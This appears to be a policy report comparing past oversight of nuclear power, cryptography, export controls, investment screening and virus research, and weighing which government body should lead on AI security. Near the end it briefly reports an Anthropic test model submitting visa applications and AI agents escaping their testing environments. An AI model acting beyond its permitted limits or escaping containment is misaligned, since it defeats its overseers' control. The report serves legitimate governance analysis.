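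The worst failures of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) came from the conflict between its two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it. In 1957 it published an estimate that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the estimate in the mid-1960s for much larger reactors, the results looked worse, and the AEC withheld them until 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and it favoured work on a new type of reactor over work on the ones utilities were already building. In the early 1970s, engineers from laboratories the AEC funded testified in public hearings that they doubted its emergency cooling standards.

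Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, while research, promotion and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. Critics today often make the opposite complaint, that the regulator has little reason to approve anything quickly because it is held responsible for accidents but not for power stations that never get built.

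The NSA both examines frontier models and uses them as a customer, so it is in a milder version of the AEC's position. The AEC's record suggests watching whether unwelcome test results come out late, and whether the people who want the technology control the budget for studying its dangers.

### Cryptography: a civilian agency that depended on a secret one

The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects American communications. These aims conflict when everyone uses the same security products. In 1984 President Reagan gave the agency a large role in securing unclassified government computers. Many members of Congress disliked this, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the job of setting standards for those computers to the civilian agency now called NIST, with the NSA as an adviser.

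This division between leading and contributing was less clear in practice than on paper. NIST had few cryptographers of its own, and in 1989 it agreed to let a working group, half of it from the NSA, review its plans. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), was among those who warned that the agreement gave the NSA more influence than lawmakers had intended.

In 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt phone calls strongly while letting the police listen in with legal authority. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and each call would carry a block of data that investigators could use to identify which key to request. The administration invited five outside experts to examine the chip's secret NSA cipher, and they found no significant weakness.

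In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the weakness was elsewhere. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock. On average, this took no more than 65,536 attempts and less than an hour. Few people wanted a phone with a government key anyway, and the scheme was abandoned within a few years. The invited experts had completed their task, but the government had defined it too narrowly.

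Dual_EC_DRBG was a more serious failure. In 2006 NIST published this NSA design as one of four approved ways to generate the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. At each step, the generator multiplies two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, by a secret number r. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of rQ and uses rP to produce its next secret state.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see the output, guess the missing 16 bits and recover rQ. Then they multiply by d:

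d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP

That gives them the next secret state, and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards. Without d, the calculation is too slow to be practical. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone had d, because nobody outside the NSA knew how it had picked the points.

NIST left the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in it. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice.

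Some of the NSA's help was useful. In the 1970s it secretly helped to strengthen an earlier standard, DES, against a method of attack that academics published only around 1990. But it also favoured a short key for DES, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a key in less than three days. Users could not tell the good advice from the bad. NIST responded by holding open competitions. In one that began in 1997, it received 15 acceptable designs, let cryptographers everywhere attack them, and chose a Belgian design that is still the standard. The competition in which an AI model broke HAWK follows the same approach.

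### Export controls: a list that took years

In 2018 Congress ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was given the main responsibility. BIS could already control previously unlisted items that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the new law mostly made that process a duty and a priority.

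BIS asked the public how to define emerging technologies in a consultation that ended in January 2019, and asked about foundational ones in August 2020. AI was among the 14 broad categories in the first consultation. In 2020 the bureau designated its first emerging technologies, which Williams Mullen's *Developments in Export Controls on "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies* describes as a narrow group of items. BIS also put a temporary control on some software for analysing satellite images, one of the first American export controls aimed at AI.

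Congress had wanted something much broader. In June 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained of "a significant delay" and an unclear method (WorldECR's *Unfinished Business* (2021)). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the commission believed the delay had left exports of these technologies unrestricted. The following spring Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, suggested that Congress move the bureau's authority over these controls to another agency if its new head could not speed them up (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Must Speed Up Foundational Tech Controls or Lose ECRA Authority* (2022)).

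A different agency would have faced the same main obstacle. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out, Congress had not defined "emerging" or "foundational" technologies, or explained how to tell them apart or why the difference mattered. A customs officer cannot enforce a control on "artificial intelligence" unless someone specifies which software it covers, what that software does and at what level of performance. The wording has to be narrow enough to allow ordinary trade but broad enough that a small redesign does not escape the control.

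In May 2022, nearly four years after the law passed, BIS announced in a proposed rule about marine toxins that it would stop classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational" (Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*). That October it imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips without waiting for a complete list. It seems officials could move quickly once they had a specific product and concern in mind.

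Staffing was the other difficulty. In June 2025, GAO reported on whether the bureau had the resources for its growing workload, which included firearms exports and controls on Russia and China. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation about workload, but said that December that it planned no further response. GAO said in May 2026 that Commerce still had no progress to report. A July letter to the bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), again raised concerns about staffing, as well as enforcement and slow rule-making.

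Lists also go out of date. The Defense Department once kept a list of militarily critical technologies, which it was supposed to update every four years. GAO found it largely out of date, and officials called it too broad and difficult to use for licensing decisions (FreightWaves' *GAO*). BIS now has an *Emerging Technology Division* that assesses how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. The last test matters a great deal for AI, because controlling something foreigners can download achieves little.

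### Investment screening: many cases, few refusals

Investment screening has the best figures of the six. A foreign buyer can get a sensitive technology by buying the company that makes it, so governments examine such deals and can block them or set conditions.

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer must get approval before taking control of certain companies in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Officials in the Investment Security Unit examine the deal, and a Cabinet Office minister decides. The unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up 15% on the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). According to the law firm Bristows, the unit reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 (4.4%) for a full assessment. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified.

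Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, ministers issued nine final orders, down from 17, and blocked only one deal (Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026)). The other eight went ahead with conditions. The most complex cases take about 110 working days, or five months (Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026)).

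The American equivalent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the defence, justice, energy and commerce departments. The Director of National Intelligence takes part without being a full member, so this is a security review under a finance ministry. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* covers 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
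| Short filings ("declarations") | 140 |
| Full filings ("notices") | 207 |
| Notices that went to a second-stage investigation | 114 |
| Notices with conditions or other protective measures | 25 |
| Notices withdrawn and abandoned over security terms | 7 |
| Deals the president prohibited | 2 |

The committee has 45 days for a first review of a notice and usually up to 45 more for an investigation. It cleared 67% of cases in the first stage, not counting days when a lack of government funding stopped the clock. Those days came to more than 120 in total, so the legal deadlines limit delays only while the government is funded.

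Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9% of British deals went through without intervention. Officials want to see many harmless deals because they cannot tell in advance which ones are harmless, though a critic could say this creates a lot of paperwork for very little. Some of the refusals concerned the kind of transfer that worries governments about AI. In 2022, for example, British ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

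Deals that nobody reports are a gap in CFIUS's reviews. In 2025 it found thousands of possible unreported deals, looked into 90, opened 62 official inquiries and asked for nine filings. Checking that companies meet its conditions is also hard. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits.

Neither Britain nor the United States makes it easy to see how many of the deals it reviews involve AI. Defence was involved in 58% of British notifications, military and dual-use goods in 23%, and critical suppliers to government in 20%, according to Knights. AI was outside the top three, so at most a fifth of notifications involved it. The British government plans to narrow the duty to notify AI deals, presumably because so many ordinary companies now use AI, and to widen it for data centres. In the United States, CFIUS sorts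 companies by industry code, and a frontier AI developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. An official would have to go through the cases one by one to count the AI companies that foreigners had tried to buy.

Delays in updating the export control lists also weaken CFIUS. Some investors must file with CFIUS only if the American company deals in "critical technologies", and the legal definition of that term relies on the lists. Until BIS lists a new technology, investors in companies developing it may not have to file.

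### Virus research: four projects in eight years

Some virologists make pathogens more dangerous on purpose to learn which natural changes to watch for. In two studies from 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that scientists widely agreed on the dangers of such work but disagreed about whether it had led to vaccines or treatments.

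The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. In 2017 the health department, HHS, set up a special review. An agency that wanted to fund a project first had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". If so, it sent the proposal to a group of experts from across the department, who weighed the risks and benefits and gave advice that the agency did not have to follow.

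GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the group had received three proposals by September 2022, all from the same institute. By July 2025 the total was four. Researchers changed three of the projects or removed parts of them, and the fourth received no funding. The review was therefore probably demanding, but its weakness was that so few projects reached it.

For comparison, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most would not have made a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, so four referrals might be the right number, but outsiders could not tell. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", which one scientist might read as "more likely than not" and another as "certain".

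GAO judges oversight of rare but terrible events by five criteria: the ability to carry out reviews, openness, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce decisions. It found weaknesses in the first two. It could not properly judge the reviewers' expertise because HHS did not disclose who they were. Officials had a serious reason to withhold the names, since staff had received threats, but HHS could have published the reviewers' qualifications alone. By December 2025, HHS still had not carried out GAO's recommendations to define the standard and explain the reviews.

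In May 2025 President Trump had already ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until new rules were ready. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for those rules had passed with nothing published. The rules came out in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The new policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and changes the review of borderline ones in several ways:

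- Agencies must create one independent body for the whole government, and it must publish its members' names.
- The body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.
- Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.
- Scientists who discover by accident that they have created something covered must stop and report it within 24 hours.
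- Breaking the rules can cost a researcher or institution up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

Officials also moved from a list of named pathogens to a test based on possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The test covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". This wording is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", though experts could still disagree about what is trivial.

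These rules address many of the auditors' complaints, and the random audits are the best part because they check projects that nobody referred. But a review that let almost everything through was followed by a halt of more than a year, which also carries risks. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

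The policy works mainly through federal funding, so a private laboratory that takes none is only encouraged to follow it. It also does not ban purely computational work, such as using software to design new pathogens, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Instead, a White House group will monitor what AI makes possible in biology.

### Strategy offices close to the prime minister

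Britain and Australia each set up a small office at the centre of government to decide which technologies mattered most and get departments to act together.

In June 2021 Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, based in the Cabinet Office, and a council of ministers that he would chair. The office could not license, block or fine anyone, so it had no caseload. In 2022 a House of Lords committee complained that too many bodies shared responsibility for science policy and that it was unclear who did what. Liz Truss dropped the council during her few weeks as prime minister, and Rishi Sunak brought it back. In February 2023 Sunak created a new science ministry and moved the office into it, after about 20 months in the Cabinet Office.

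Australia had a similar office in the prime minister's department. In 2021 it helped produce a national plan and a list of 63 critical technologies. After the change of government in 2022, the work moved to the industry ministry, which in 2023 cut the list to seven broad fields, including AI.

It is hard to say what either office caught or missed. They produced lists of priorities, and listing AI as a priority does not tell a regulator what action to take. The moves were not necessarily failures, because a ministry has the staff and budget to carry out a plan. But they show how much such an office depends on one leader's interest. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could have the same weakness.

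In the same reorganisation of February 2023, Sunak also moved Britain's investment screening unit from the business ministry to the Cabinet Office. Companies still had to file, and the unit's work continued much as before, because Parliament had given it duties, powers and deadlines in law.

### Lessons that recur

| Case | Reviewer and powers | Cases and speed | Caught | Missed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
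| Nuclear power | AEC; could refuse a licence | Permits took 12 to 18 months or more | Unsafe sites such as Bodega Bay | Doubts about emergency cooling, for years | Congress split it in 1974 |
| Cryptography | NIST, with NSA advice; set federal standards | A few standards, each taking years | DES weaknesses, in secret | Flaws in Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG | Open competitions, more NIST expertise |
| Export controls | BIS; could require export licences | Narrow items only in the first four years | Some software, toxins | Most of the broad categories | BIS dropped the two-way distinction |
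| Investment screening | UK minister; CFIUS and the president; could block deals | 1,324 UK and 347 US filings in a year; weeks to months | One UK and two US deals blocked, others changed | Some unreported deals | UK to revise which deals need notifying |
| Virus research | HHS group; advice only | Four projects by July 2025 | All four changed or unfunded | Unknown, as few reached it | Funding ban and a single review body |
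| Strategy offices | Central officials; no legal powers | No caseload | Hard to trace | Hard to trace | Both moved to ministries |

Reviews often failed at the first step, when somebody decided what the reviewers would see. HHS reviewers depended on referrals from agencies that wanted to fund the research. The experts who reviewed the Clipper chip saw the cipher but not the weak checksum. Investment screening avoids much of this because the law tells companies when to file, and officials can call in a deal that nobody reported. A government setting up a review of AI should ask early who can send it a case and whether reviewers can open one themselves. If referrals stay close to zero while the technology spreads, someone should check a random sample of what was not referred.

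Separating promotion from safety helps, but a legally separate body can remain dependent on others for expertise or money. NIST was formally in charge of its standards but deferred to the NSA for years because the NSA had the cryptographers. The AEC's safety staff needed research money that the promoters controlled. A new lead body for AI could end up like NIST if all its expertise came from AI companies or an intelligence agency. One sign of this would be that it had never rejected their advice.

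Outsiders found many of the worst mistakes. Blaze, Shumow and Ferguson worked for private companies, and auditors exposed the weak points in the virus reviews. They could do this because they had something to examine, such as a chip, a published standard or an official's files. But NIST did not act on a 2007 public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG until 2013, after a scandal. Reviewers therefore need both a way to receive serious outside criticism and a duty to answer it by a fixed date.

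The speed of a review depended more on how clearly someone had defined the task than on how important the subject was. Congress considered emerging technologies vital in 2018, but officials spent years deciding what the term meant. British investment officials handle more than a thousand filings a year because they know what counts as a filing and when the deadline is. However, companies can arrange their affairs to stay just outside a clear definition, so officials also need some power to review cases that the wording misses.

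### Where AI differs

The government began with a monopoly on nuclear technology and set the terms on which companies could enter the field. Federal agencies fund much of the virus research they worry about, so they can attach conditions to the money. Private companies developed frontier AI largely with investors' money and do not depend on research grants. Some want government contracts, which gives officials a little leverage, but a company could refuse the contract and release the model anyway. A binding review would need a law that covers private development at home, which neither investment screening nor the virus policy does.

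Most of these reviews would also be too slow to keep up with AI. A complex British investment case takes about as long as open-weight models recently took to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. A model reviewed on the 90-day timetable for virus research could be out of date soon afterwards, and a four-year export list would span many generations of models. But testers can run software thousands of times in a day, far more often than virologists can repeat an experiment on ferrets. A review of AI could therefore be much faster if staff prepared the tests before the model arrived.

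The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody can recall an open-weight model, because it is so easy to copy, whereas a minister who regrets approving a takeover can sometimes make the buyer sell.

Cryptography is the closest precedent. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away an encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad even though the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls. Training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than writing PGP did, so officials have a better chance of finding the developer before release. Once the model's weights are public, officials are in much the same position as those who tried to stop PGP.

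## Choosing which body leads

A government that wants to contact a developer before a dangerous model's weights become public has to decide in advance who will call the company, who will assess its answers, and who will be accountable for the result. Most governments have given this work to whichever organisation already had people interested in AI. Britain and the United States put their AI institutes in civilian ministries, and France gave its security secretariat part of the work. In October 2026, President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a new task force.

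### Seven criteria

An official comparing candidates could check each of these:

- Access to secrets: staff have security clearances, and the intelligence agencies send them relevant material without waiting for a request.
- Technical staff: the body employs people whom a frontier company would also want to hire.
- Trust: companies hand over unreleased models and admit to accidents, and outside researchers are willing to help.
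- Reach: it can get the defence, health and energy ministries to do things they would rather not do.
- Independence: the people who judge the risks are not also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.
- Accountability: a named person answers to the legislature, and legislators can find out what the body did.
- Survival: it keeps its staff and duties when the government changes.

Some of the qualities wanted in a lead body conflict. People who work with secrets every day publish less, so outside researchers have less reason to trust them. Good technical staff often come from AI companies and may want to go back, which weakens the body's independence. An office that works directly for the head of government has influence across departments while that leader is interested, but the next leader may close it.

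How much each criterion matters depends on the decision. Technical staff and trust matter most for testing a model before release, because a company that expects leaks or incompetence will share less with the lead body. If a foreign state steals a model, reach and access to secrets matter more.

### A science or industry ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a £100 million government taskforce on AI models. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and to the technology secretary. That November Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the science ministry. Labour ministers kept it after the 2024 election.

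In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He narrowed its remit to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute formed a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. It already worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. Later that year, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became its interim director. A civilian institute can therefore get a good deal of access to intelligence and defence bodies by hiring from them and working with them.

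The defence partnership worried some researchers. Heidy Khlaaf, in a statement for the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the weaknesses of frontier models in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry, which is a fair standard for any institute in a ministry that also promotes AI. On the day AISI was renamed, its ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. The agreement does not seem to have silenced AISI, which has since published alarming results about Anthropic's models, but outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish.

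AISI's main strength is its staff. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier AI company. AISI will share the £500 million in the latest Budget with other programmes, so its own share is unclear.

AISI's legal position is weaker. Companies voluntarily agree to give it their models before release. In late 2024 Kyle promised to make such agreements binding and give the institute more independence. But two years later it was still a directorate of the ministry, so any science secretary could reorganise it without asking Parliament.

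The American institute has fared worse. President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The following year Congress allotted it up to $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's later annual budget. Its first director left soon after Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also told it to guard against foreign governments' "burdensome" regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore judges AI companies' products while also helping those companies avoid rules abroad.

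CAISI survived the change of government, but its role as a hub for classified testing was less protected because it came from a Biden memorandum. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump's NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum. Under Trump's executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. A president can shrink an institute without closing it by giving the important decisions to someone else.

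### A security secretariat

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) in January 2025, just before it hosted an international AI summit. The SGDSN and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer the institute. The SGDSN is the secretariat that serves the prime minister on defence and security and prepares the meetings of the president's security council.

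The French government formed INESIA from four existing organisations, without creating a new legal body. They are ANSSI, the national cyber agency, which belongs to the SGDSN; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, a laboratory that tests and certifies products; and PEReN, a group of data scientists who help regulators study digital platforms. Together they study risks to national security, support AI regulation and measure how well models work.

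This gives INESIA an advantage that AISI and CAISI lack. The SGDSN has spent decades getting ministries to agree, including on which weapons French companies may export. If INESIA's researchers found that a model could help people make a nerve agent, the SGDSN could take the result to the defence, interior and health ministries without first having to justify its involvement. The researchers at Inria can keep publishing as civilian scientists.

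INESIA's survival also does not depend on any one leader. François Bayrou was prime minister when the institute began and lost office in September of the same year. The institute continued, while some offices with stronger political backing did not.

But each of the four members has its own managers, budget and older duties. Inria's scientists may prefer research that earns academic credit, and ANSSI has to respond when hackers attack a hospital. If both were short of staff in the same month, they could easily postpone INESIA's evaluations. The arrangement also brings industry promotion back in, because the economy ministry wants French AI companies such as Mistral to succeed and its business directorate helps steer the work that would judge their models. It would be useful to check whether INESIA publishes critical findings about French models as readily as about American and Chinese ones.

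### An intelligence chief

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in the lead. Three other officials share the leadership: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to Ruberry. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

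Clayton has an unusual background for an intelligence chief. He was a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, before the Senate confirmed him earlier in 2026. He has called AI a "national security issue" and opposes a pause in development because other countries would continue, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). So it is hard to know whether Trump chose him because he runs national intelligence or because of his own background and views. If it was his background and views, other governments can learn little from the arrangement about whether their own intelligence chiefs would do the job well.

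Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period in which it must work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that date, the deadline is 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

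Its leaders have divided up other jobs. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

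Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by 19 October, and that the force was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Two weeks is too short a time to form much more than first impressions, and the harder choices were still ahead.

The most obvious objection is that a spy chief now leads what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions". In the 1970s, Congress discovered that the intelligence agencies had been spying on Americans, and governments have restricted their work at home since. A company's incident report could easily include private conversations between Americans and a chatbot. Even if Clayton's staff never see them, users and companies may suspect that they do, and companies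 may then report less.

Clayton's office also has a different purpose, which is to oversee the intelligence agencies. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that these agencies could not work as a cohesive whole, and it recommended a national director to oversee them (Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence*). The office has experience of coordination, but among agencies that share a budget process and a culture of secrecy. It has no comparable influence over the health department or a power company. It has also been shrinking. In August 2025 Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%.

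*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no budget or statutory authority. It therefore relies on its members' own powers, which creates a conflict. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, over agents that escaped from their testing environments. The FTC can demand documents, which gives the force some power. But a lawyer at an AI company would hesitate to send a frank account of an escaped agent to a force that Ferguson helps to lead. For this reason, aviation regulators have long protected people who report near misses. The force could do something similar by keeping incident reports away from the FTC's investigators except in cases of serious wrongdoing.

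Independence is a greater worry. The force's task reportedly includes preventing "overregulation" (AFP, in the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The council that will write the force's risk report is even closer to the industry. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, co-chair it, and when Trump appointed its members, Sacks said it would help America lead and win in AI (AIP). The first 13 members included Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council*. Meta, Nvidia and Google are three of the accord's six signatories.

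These members know the technology well, and the report may still be tough. Sacks has since backed warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the report finds that "model control" is mostly sound, few people outside the industry will believe it. The simplest remedy would be to publish the evidence and ask researchers with no stake in the companies to review it.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). One model, which he knows from finance, is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. The SEC approves the rules and can overturn the punishments. This works because the law generally requires brokers to join. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the White House accord but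 declined to sign it, and nobody could make them. A self-regulatory body for AI would likewise be unable to make companies join unless Congress acted.

### A new agency or a coordinator

A government unhappy with its existing organisations could create a new one. In April 2024 four US senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed federal oversight of frontier models, limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. They left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a committee of several agencies or a new agency. The bill that followed in December would have created a new office inside the Commerce Department, but it did not become law. Even legislators who wanted a strong overseer apparently preferred to use a department that already had staff and premises.

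Spain created a new agency, AESIA, which opened in A Coruña in 2024 and supervises how companies and public bodies follow the EU's AI rules. It is a working example of a specialised AI regulator, but its job has little to do with national security, and the European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models.

The main advantage of a new agency is that legislators can write its duties from scratch. They could forbid it to promote the industry, guarantee its budget for several years and give it staff with security clearances from the beginning. The main disadvantage is that a new agency takes time to become effective. The US Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with staff from 22 agencies, and 20 years later GAO still listed the department's management as high-risk. An AI agency would be far smaller and should settle faster, but it could still miss several generations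 of models while it hired people and found an office.

A coordinator in the leader's office is quicker to set up. Sacks became the White House "AI and crypto czar" with little more than an announcement, advised on policy for about a year, and left. NPR also called Clayton a czar, but it is unclear what, if anything, Clayton inherited from Sacks, because Congress had not created an office for either of them.

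Cyber security shows how to make such a post last. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished the job of White House cyber coordinator. Congress disliked the gap and in 2021 created the post of National Cyber Director by law. The Senate must confirm the director, who has the right to review agencies' cyber budgets. Presidents of both parties have since filled the post, and abolishing it would take an act of Congress. But the director cannot order an agency to do anything, so a determined secretary of defence can still ignore the office. A similar office for AI would be small and fairly cheap, but it would need somebody else to do the technical work.

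Britain's AI Cabinet Committee is close to this model. Prime Minister Burnham chairs it, so he can settle a dispute between ministries in a single meeting, but no statute protects the committee after he leaves office.

### China, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU

China gives a large role to a political body, the Cyberspace Administration, which doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission that President Xi chairs. Since 2023, companies have had to pass its security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The Administration has the reach and legal power that AISI lacks, but its assessments pay close attention to political content. The power to stop a launch helps against catastrophic risks only if the body that holds it looks for them, and a Chinese developer could satisfy the censors with a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

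Japan and South Korea both separate political leadership from technical work. Japan opened its AI institute in February 2024 inside an agency of the economy ministry, and a 2025 law created an AI headquarters that includes every minister and is led by the prime minister. South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, is part of a government research centre for electronics, while the president chairs a national AI committee. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and exempts AI that the state uses only for defence or national security. In both countries the leader focuses mainly on economic growth, so any risk the institute finds has to compete with growth for the leader's attention.

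Canada placed its AI safety institute in the industry ministry in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute pays academics to do part of the research, which probably helps with trust but makes urgent classified work harder. Since 2025 Canada has also had a minister for AI, whose job includes helping companies adopt it.

The EU has stronger legal powers than any of these democracies, but the weakest claim to lead on security. Its AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as models helping people make weapons or humans losing control of a model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request information, evaluate models and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and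 the act exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

This exemption covers what the state does with AI, and it does not excuse a company from checking whether its public chatbot helps terrorists. If a company sells one model to the public and to an army, the act covers the public version and leaves the army's use to national law. In practice, the AI Office may know from a company's paperwork that its security is poor, while French intelligence knows that a foreign service is trying to get in. Neither can judge the danger properly without both facts.

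### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their officials cannot visit training sites or threaten a developer's licence, and a developer with limited time may not bother to give them early access to its models. These countries still face the consequences if a model helps criminals attack their hospitals.

People in Australia have argued in detail about who should be responsible for the risk. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, called for a pause on mandatory rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. The researchers behind the Australian risk survey replied in The Strategist that September that general-purpose AI was already a clear gap in regulation.

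Two months later, the government announced the institute they wanted, an AI Safety Institute within the industry department, to open in early 2026, and gave it A$29.9 million. Its work includes testing models, advising regulators and pointing out gaps in the law. However, the national AI plan that followed in December relied on existing laws and regulators and did not adopt the mandatory guardrails that earlier ministers had considered. The institute can therefore tell ministers about a risk that nobody is responsible for, but cannot take charge of it.

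Suppose an American company told the US government that thieves had stolen a model able to break into power networks. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, would probably hear first, through its close ties with the NSA. The institute could explain what the model can do. The Department of Home Affairs administers the critical infrastructure law, which in extreme cases lets ministers direct a company's response to a cyber attack. These arrangements could work well, but no official would clearly be in charge of advising ministers if they also had to decide whether Australian businesses should stop using the company's other models.

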